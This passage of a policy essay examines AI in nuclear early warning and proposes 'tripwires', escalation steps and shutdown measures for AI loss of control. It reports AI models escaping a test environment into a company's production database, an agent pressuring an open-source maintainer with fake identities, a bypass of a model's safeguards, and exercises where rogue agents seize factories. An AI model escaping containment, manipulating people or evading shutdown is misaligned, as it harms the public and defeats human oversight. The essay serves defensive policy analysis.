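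The UN General Assembly made the widest demand on 1 December 2025. Its resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that these systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) describes the resolution as the Assembly's first attempt to address these risks.

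The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United Nations lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, gives some of the nuclear-armed states' reasons. France, Britain and the United States objected that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for command systems. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan complained that the resolution left out risks outside command systems.

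The opponents were probably willing to make a promise about the launch decision itself but not about every computer that feeds into it. Three of them had already promised not to let machines launch missiles, so these votes don't show that the opponents want machines to do so.

| Link | US and China, 2024 | France, Britain and US, 2022 | US law | UN resolution, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | No | If "critical to informing" | No | Depends on the country's definition |
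| Assessment | No | If "critical to informing" | No | Depends on the country's definition |
| Options | No | If "critical to informing" | No | Depends on the country's definition |
| Decision | Yes | Yes | Implied | Yes |
| Launch | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Talks in 2026 did little to fill the gaps. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference failed to address AI and nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). On 4 December, a conference of the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. Its declaration mentions early warning systems, which the American and Chinese presidents had left out. But according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted that conference, so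 the call came only from countries without nuclear launch systems.

### How AI could shape a decision that a person makes

The main gap in the pledges is that they don't cover the warning systems that inform a launch decision. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. Sunlight reflected from clouds had registered as missile launches. If an AI had combined the readings and shown Petrov only the words "attack, high confidence", he would have lost a detail that made him doubt the warning. This would not have broken any pledge about launch authority, because a person would still have made the decision.

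An AI that is right 99.99% of the time could still mislead an officer who relies on that figure, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose sensors pick up 1,000 events a year that might be an attack, such as space launches, missile tests and large fires. The AI will misjudge one in 10,000 of them, which means a false alarm about once every ten years. If a real attack comes once in a thousand years, there will be about 100 false alarms for every genuine alarm, so any given alarm will have about a 1% chance of being real.

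The usual protection against false alarms is a second kind of sensor. If a radar with the same error rate must confirm each alarm, and its errors are independent of the satellites', a false alarm will get through only about once in 100,000 years, and a confirmed alarm will be about 99% likely to be genuine. But if one AI model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, a single flaw in the model could produce both errors, and the radar would add much less protection than if its errors were independent.

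AI can also narrow the options a leader sees. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-generated options that leave out more creative solutions. If a president sees three possible strikes but not the option of waiting for radar confirmation or telephoning the other side, the software has already made part of the decision. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, considers the "human in the loop" principle necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions or on ways to hold one another to account. Drone operators who approve targets in seconds face a similar problem, but a nuclear commander may face the choice only once, with no record of past approvals to study.

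This kind of support already exists. Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the commander of American nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission of analysing vast streams of data. The quotation does not show which links of the chain use AI.

### Could AI make warning safer?

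Supporters of AI in these systems reasonably argue that it could sort sensor data faster than people can and give leaders more time. In the submarine example, an AI that cut warning and assessment from five minutes to three would give the president seven minutes instead of five. A better classifier might also have recognised the sunlight that older automation misread in 1983. Missing a real attack is a danger too, and a government that fears its sensors might miss one has a reason to put its forces on higher alert.

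The main reply is that AI has very little data to learn from. Su and colleagues point out that there have been few nuclear crises, so developers may fall back on large language models. They also cite several studies and war games which found that such models could contribute to escalation or nuclear use. An opponent might also corrupt the training data so that the system ignores a particular threat. Under pressure, people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over their own judgement. RSIS adds that a model's advice can look more objective than a colleague's.

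The benefits of AI are most credible in detection and least credible in assessment and the drafting of options, where data are scarcest. Countries launch hundreds of rockets a year, so developers can train and test a launch-detection system on real examples. They have no real examples of a large nuclear attack from which a system could learn to recognise one or to judge which response would best end it.

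Saving time also helps only if leaders use it to think. At a Federation of American Scientists meeting of more than 60 specialists in February 2026, one panellist argued that slow responses can calm a crisis because they leave time for diplomacy. If both sides speed up their warning systems and then shorten their procedures to match, neither leader gains any time.

### Proposals that go further

Participants at the Federation's meeting identified eight uses of AI in nuclear forces, from weapons research and maintenance to advising the president. They generally saw research as less risky and thought decision support could be extremely risky. The resulting options would keep launch authority away from AI, define narrow roles for any decision-support tool, and favour uses such as maintenance and sorting images. They also include special tests of false alarms, resistance to manipulation, and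 how well people and AI perform together.

One option, the "firebreaks" the Federation wants, is close to a tripwire. Firebreaks would stop a tool introduced for a supporting job from gradually moving into a more sensitive one without new review, testing and authorisation. The indicator would be the job the tool does, and the threshold would be its first use in a higher-risk job. If a program that predicts when radar parts will fail also started judging whether the radar's signals were reliable, the armed forces would have to disconnect it from the second job until the review was complete. Auditors with security clearance could check this by examining the system's connections, as inspectors could at a power station.

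For early warning, Su and colleagues suggest that states discuss red lines on how much AI, and what type, they integrate into nuclear systems. The arithmetic of false alarms supports keeping learned AI out of at least one of the two sensor systems that must agree. Each government could adopt this limit alone and would have a selfish reason to keep to it, because a false alarm would endanger its own population first.

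A minimum decision time would be a much larger change. The Federation includes no fixed number of minutes in its options, but it asks governments to avoid designs that automatically shorten deliberation in a crisis. In their 2022 paper, France, Britain and the United States similarly promised procedures that give leaders "sufficient time". Suppose a country required ten minutes between the assessment and any order to launch. Its president has only five in the submarine example, so the country would have to be ready to absorb the attack and retaliate afterwards. A minimum decision time would therefore change how a country plans to fight. Kimball proposes this change directly, urging states to give up plans for prompt retaliation.

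Keeping launch decisions with people is easier for a country whose missiles can survive a first strike, and AI could make their survival less certain. Su and colleagues warn that states that fear for their forces' survival could move towards launching on warning. Better tracking of mobile launchers might therefore shorten decision times even if every government kept AI out of its own command system.

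Confidence-building measures, such as agreed definitions, regular talks, incident reports and better crisis communications, require less of governments. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states begin by identifying which attributes of AI systems they find destabilising. Kimball proposes adding regular reports from military officials on their use of AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits.

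| Measure | What another state could observe |
|---|---|
| Only people may launch | The published policy, but not the software or procedures |
| Limits on AI in early warning | The radars and some facts about the satellites, but not the program that interprets their data |
| Minimum decision time | Almost nothing about the rule itself; some signs of whether forces are ready for prompt launch |
| Firebreaks and testing | Nothing, unless the government shares the results |
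| Regular reports on AI use | What the reports contain, but not whether they are complete |
| Crisis hotlines and joint exercises | Whether the other side takes part and answers |

The best evidence would come from how the weapons are stored. If a country stores its warheads several hours' drive from its missiles, no program can launch them within minutes, whatever software the country uses. Satellites can watch storage sites and roads, and inspectors could open a sample of missiles to confirm that they carry no warheads. This would not work for submarines on patrol, which carry their warheads and must stay hidden. The legal basis for US and Russian inspections also ended in February 2026, when New START, the last treaty that let the two countries inspect each other's long-range nuclear forces, expired.

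## What happens when a tripwire is crossed

A tripwire protects people only if somebody acts once a count passes the line. The response has five steps, shown here for the cap of 100,000 robots on any one update channel:

1. Alarm: a manufacturer's monthly report shows that its channel now reaches 104,000 robots.
2. Check: inspectors compare the report with server logs to rule out an error, such as counting scrapped machines.
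3. Decision: an official with the legal power to stop shipments orders the manufacturer to stop them.
4. Action: the manufacturer splits the fleet in two and hands the keys for one half to another organisation.
5. Test: inspectors pick 300 robots at random from that half and send each an update signed with the old key.

If all 300 robots reject the update, inspectors can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of that half would accept it. But 1% of 52,000 robots is still 520, so inspectors might want a larger sample. On a power grid, the action might be to return to older automation and manual switching, and the test would be whether staff can get through an evening peak without the AI.

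All five steps have to fit within the response delay. The placement rule used a two-year delay, so a government that spends 18 months arguing about the alarm has six months left for everything else.

### The alarm

The most detailed warning scale comes from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. The warning level depends on where and how often AI systems show seven kinds of behaviour: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing a goal the designers did not intend, and gradually drifting from safe conduct.

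| Level | What observers must have seen |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | None of the behaviours, in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | The behaviours only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that found the same behaviour |
| 3, high | A consistent pattern across deployments; two or more behaviours in one system; or incidents growing more frequent or sophisticated |
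| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more behaviours in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm; or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Failed control mechanisms, with harm at scale; or an AI pursuing its own objectives, with effects cascading through infrastructure |

No level requires a response, so nobody has to do anything when the level rises from 2 to 3. The levels also describe how AI systems behave, not how many machines they control. A regulator could use the levels to limit what AI systems control, for example by banning new connections between a model and the power grid once that model reaches Level 3.

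In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* applied the scale to real incidents and put them at Level 2. In one, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, taking about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. In another, during a British government test, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused.

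That rating is debatable. IST linked the British case to three of the seven behaviours, but two behaviours in one system can be enough for Level 3, and three in one case is among the signs of Level 4. The table doesn't make clear whether a case must show all the signs of Level 4 or only some. This ambiguity does little harm in a briefing, but if a Level 3 rating stopped a factory, the owner would have good grounds to insist on Level 2.

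People improvised all their responses after the incidents. Advocacy groups asked for a federal investigation, a House subcommittee requested a briefing, and state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. OpenAI also brought in two outside organisations to assess the models' behaviour, though one, METR, stressed that its review would be brief and answer only specific questions.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that by Level 4, dangerous systems may already be in wide use and there may be too little time left to contain them. A government that used the scale as a tripwire would therefore need to trigger its main response at Level 2 or 3.

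### The check and the decision

A year before these incidents, RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when losing control of an AI should set off an emergency response. Detection relied mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside validation. The report recommended that governments agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, consider making incident reports compulsory, and protect whistleblowers at AI companies. It also recommended that developers write and rehearse escalation procedures and prepare fast, flexible containment measures.

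They also warned that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Factories and robots are among the resources that would make containment harder, which is a strong argument for tripwires on physical power.

Exercises with officials suggest what would take up time after a tripwire is crossed. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise run four times with the same scenario, with current and former American officials among the players. In the scenario, an attack on cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are now taking over factories.

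The players first wanted to know who was responsible, because the possible answers called for incompatible responses. An attack by China would be an act of war, while a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China. But they also found steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots. Where possible, a tripwire should trigger steps like these, because the check then only has to confirm that the count is right.

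The players also thought the government's ability to shut down physical systems was poor. They did not know which infrastructure to unplug or what the side effects would be, and many of the robots might come from foreign manufacturers. Impressions from a game can't establish what the government could really do, but these suggest that an order to "shut down the robots" would be hard to carry out without the deployment reports and stop circuits already described.

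*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems in exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The players faced a wave of cyberattacks by criminals using a fictional AI model. Without agreed triggers, they spent their time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They could not assess the model independently and relied on what its developer told them. The government in the scenario had also funded that developer, so acting against it meant admitting a mistake. A government that subsidises robot makers would have the same conflict of interest.

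Chatham House, a British policy institute, recommends preparing measures in advance for particular kinds of crisis, because improvising a response from scratch would probably take too long. Somebody also needs the legal authority to use those measures. The American think tank CNAS (2025) found that the US government's AI Action Plan left questions about authorities unresolved.

### The action and the test

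*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes limits on training AI systems from limits on running them, and points out that once a dangerous system exists, governments have to concentrate on where it runs. A pause in training would not stop a model that already controls a fleet of robots.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts the possible actions into three classes by how much they disrupt:

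- Class 0 affects at most one data centre, for example by isolating a single system.
- Class 1 restricts important infrastructure, for example by closing groups of data centres, cutting parts of a network or recalling robots.
- Class 2 shuts down power and production on a wide scale, which would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

Even after the immediate danger is over, if staff restore the connections before removing the cause, they recreate the conditions that led to the alarm. Gruetzemacher therefore suggests restarting systems in a "safe mode", with limited functions, until people have verified that the threat is gone. For robots, this might mean running a few hundred at reduced speed inside a fenced site before the rest return to work. If the cause was an AI that resists control, good behaviour in safe mode is weaker evidence that full operation is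 safe, since such a system might behave well until the restrictions end.

### How often an alarm would be real

Suppose AI control really crosses the line in 2% of years. The tripwire catches 90% of these crossings, but it also sounds in 5% of the years without one. Over 1,000 such years, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real crossing | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No crossing | 49 | 931 | 980 |
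| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms (about 27%) are real. As with nuclear warnings, false alarms outnumber real ones because the real event is rare. There is a 39% chance that the first three alarms would all be false, which could lead officials to ignore the fourth.

A second check makes alarms much more reliable. If inspectors confirm 90% of real alarms and 5% of false ones, about 16 real alarms and two or three false ones remain, so a confirmed alarm is 87% likely to be real. However, inspectors also dismiss about two of the 18 real alarms, and the check uses up part of the response delay. The improvement also depends on independent evidence, because inspectors who rely on the same company records that set off the alarm will repeat the company's mistakes.

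Nobody knows the true figures, but if real crossings happened in 10% of years, two thirds of alarms would be real even without a second check. The share of real alarms should therefore rise as the number of robots grows and crossings become more likely. An official who learned to distrust alarms when crossings were rare might be wrong to keep distrusting them.

### Why the same alarm may justify less later

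An alarm that is 27% likely to be real can still justify action if acting is cheap enough. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, H the harm to expect from a real crossing if nobody acts, and C the cost of acting. If the action reliably prevents the harm, it is worthwhile when

p × H > C

Dividing both sides by H gives p > C/H. The table uses an invented harm of $10 trillion and a cost that rises as society comes to depend on the robots.

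| Response | Cost | Chance needed | Alarm alone (27%) | Confirmed alarm (87%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop new deliveries while robots are few | $50 billion | 0.5% | Act | Act |
| Withdraw robots from half of all warehouses | $1 trillion | 10% | Act | Act |
| Switch off robots that run most warehouses and farms | $4 trillion | 40% | Don't act | Act |
| Switch off robots that nobody can replace | $9 trillion | 90% | Don't act | Don't act |

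The alarm is equally reliable in every row, but officials have to wait for confirmation in the third row, and even a confirmed alarm isn't enough in the last. A late shutdown may also be less likely to work. If it worked only half the time, the chance needed in the third row would double to 80%.

The argument depends on the cost growing faster than the harm. More robots could also do more damage. If the harm had doubled to $20 trillion by the third row, the chance needed to justify a shutdown would be 20%, and the first alarm would be enough again. For harms as large as human extinction, C/H stays tiny at almost any cost. Officials may still hesitate, because the shutdown's costs are certain and immediate, and the public would blame them if the alarm proved false.

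Governments can also make a shutdown less damaging. Gruetzemacher recommends investing in food supplies, medicine supply chains and backup power, partly because leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know the country can survive it. Manual fallback also limits the damage. A warehouse company that keeps enough trained staff to do half its work without robots loses much less by switching them off, though it pays for those staff every year. Officials can also stop new deliveries of robots, which is less damaging than a full shutdown even when robots run most of the economy, but leaves the existing robots in place.

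### Automatic and discretionary triggers

An automatic trigger acts as soon as a measurement passes a set threshold, while a discretionary trigger leaves the decision to a person. Gruetzemacher would use automatic circuit breakers mainly for accidents, such as AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow, because disconnecting the systems stops the problem. For an AI that resists control, the paper recommends a series of increasingly severe steps that officials authorise one at a time and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

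The main risk of an automatic trigger is a harmful false alarm. At the rate in the example, the trigger would fire wrongly about once every 20 years. That would be tolerable if it paused robot deliveries but disastrous if it cut power nationwide, and Gruetzemacher considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for Class 2. The exception is when people have already lost the ability to carry out a response themselves. Automatic triggers are also vulnerable to sabotage, since anyone who can falsify the count can set them off.

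The paper also recommends that a circuit breaker disconnect the system if the breaker itself is compromised. This is sensible for a data centre, but on a power grid or in a hospital, sudden disconnection could injure people. Control there should pass by default to older automation or to staff.

Discretion lets officials consider facts nobody foresaw, but it also lets them delay, give in to the robots' owners, or punish a company they dislike.

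A regulator could make cheap, reversible steps automatic and leave expensive ones to officials. For example, robot deliveries might stop automatically at the threshold and stay paused until a named official publishes the reasons for resuming them. The owners would press the official to lift the pause quickly, so the law should also say what evidence the official needs.

### Five years from violation to withdrawal

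A government may respond slowly to a violation even when it believes the evidence, as the United States did with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. In the 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014 the US government publicly declared that Russia had violated it by testing a new cruise missile. American officials had raised the issue with Russia the year before, and later said that the missile's development had probably begun in the mid-2000s. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019, five years after its public declaration.

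The treaty required only six months' notice of withdrawal. American officials spent the rest of that time trying to persuade Russia to comply and their allies to accept the evidence, much of which was secret. Russia denied the violation, said the missile's range was below 500 kilometres, and accused the United States of breaking the treaty itself. NATO's foreign ministers formally backed the American finding only in December 2018.

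The treaty had an exact threshold but no agreed response to a violation. Leaving it allowed the United States to build similar missiles but did not remove any Russian ones. The violation was not the only reason for leaving, since American officials also complained that the treaty did not bind China.

The Russian missile case shows that people can detect a forbidden machine and still take years to act. If robots doubled every year, a tripwire would have to be set at about 3% of the dangerous level to allow for a five-year delay. A domestic regulator should take less time, because it can order a company to comply, whereas Washington could not order Russia to destroy its missiles. California needed only six days to restrict Waymo. Waiting was also less dangerous with the missiles than it would be with robots that could build more robots, because missiles, like centrifuges, do not multiply by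 themselves.

### The June 2026 withdrawal of two AI models

The US government acted much faster against Anthropic. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June 2026, the company received a Commerce Department letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours, Anthropic had withdrawn both models from everyone, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and the company said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

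The government could act quickly because it used an "is-informed letter", which takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule needs. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access. The government had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

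David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models could also find. Rozenshtein thinks the legal basis was plausible but calls the letter "standardless".

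No published threshold triggered the order, so it was a discretionary decision rather than a tripwire. On 3 August, five senators asked the administration what standards determine whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the administration had still not released its framework for advanced models. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns that developers can now lose their main products with little notice, under criteria the public has never seen. The Center for American Progress calls the result de facto licensing.

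The response was also broader than the order. The letter concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic had to disable the models for all its customers because it could not reliably sort them by nationality. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that allied governments lost access to a model important to their security. This was an early sign that acting is becoming more disruptive, and a reason to develop ways to restrict only part of a system before an emergency occurs.

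The case shows that a government can have a model switched off within hours when the model runs on one company's servers and the company obeys. Such an order would not stop robots that carry their own copy of the model, or a hostile party that had seized the servers. A fast shutdown could also be dangerous in physical systems. If the model had been deciding how much power each station generated, and staff needed a day to take over, a shutdown within hours could have caused a blackout. The controls lasted only 18 days, so the case does not show that the government would keep such a system switched off for long.

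### Objections to tripwires in general

Some critics doubt there would be a clear moment to act. Companies hand over one task at a time, staff forget how to do the work, and no single day looks different from the day before. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) borrows a phrase from Hemingway to suggest that control might disappear "gradually, and then suddenly". This is a serious problem for alarms that depend on somebody noticing a crisis, but it is also the best reason to set a number beforehand. A law can create a clear moment to act if, for example, permission to add robots expires whenever the national total doubles, unless the government renews it. Officials would still be tempted to raise the threshold as the total approached it. To make that harder, the law could delay any such increase for a year and require a public vote.

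Another objection, strongest against long halts in production, is that rivals will not stop. If a rival's stock of robots doubles every year, it grows by about 19% during a three-month pause and fourfold during a two-year pause. The best reply is to prefer responses that protect a country whatever its rivals do, such as splitting update channels and training staff to run the grid by hand. Governments could make longer halts conditional, ending them after a few months unless rivals verifiably join.

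Rival countries may also share some of the fear. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The listing shows that Chinese officials take the danger seriously, but not that they would halt production. Companies can undermine a halt too. In the second half of the European exercises, a rival developer released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the governments lost their leverage over the first developer.

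A tripwire can also reassure people falsely. In the worked example, a year without an alarm lowers the chance of a crossing that year from 2% to about 0.2%. But suppose half of the real dangers arise in ways the tripwire doesn't measure, such as an AI that works through people it has bribed. The tripwire would then catch only 45% of them, and a year without an alarm would lower the chance only to about 1.2%. Regulators should publish what each tripwire leaves out and test it by planting false records that ought to set it off. Inspectors could do this with the false targets they show to drone operators.

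Finally, the people who respond may depend on the AI they are trying to stop. Hugging Face detected the intrusion largely with its own AI-based defences, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). That is a reason to keep using such defences, but officials who ask a compromised model to count robots or draft shutdown orders could receive misleading answers. Buying a second system from another company helps less than it seems to, because models from both OpenAI and Anthropic took unsanctioned actions in the incidents that IST reviewed.

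The most reliable answer is to keep one complete response procedure, from alarm to action, that uses no advanced AI. Inspectors would count a sample of robots themselves, officials would have a printed list of whom to call, and staff would operate physical switches. Players in Smith and colleagues' exercises also wanted secure communications and backup systems for infrastructure. This procedure would be slower than one that uses AI, so the government should measure the delay in a drill with the AI switched off and set the tripwire early enough to allow for it.
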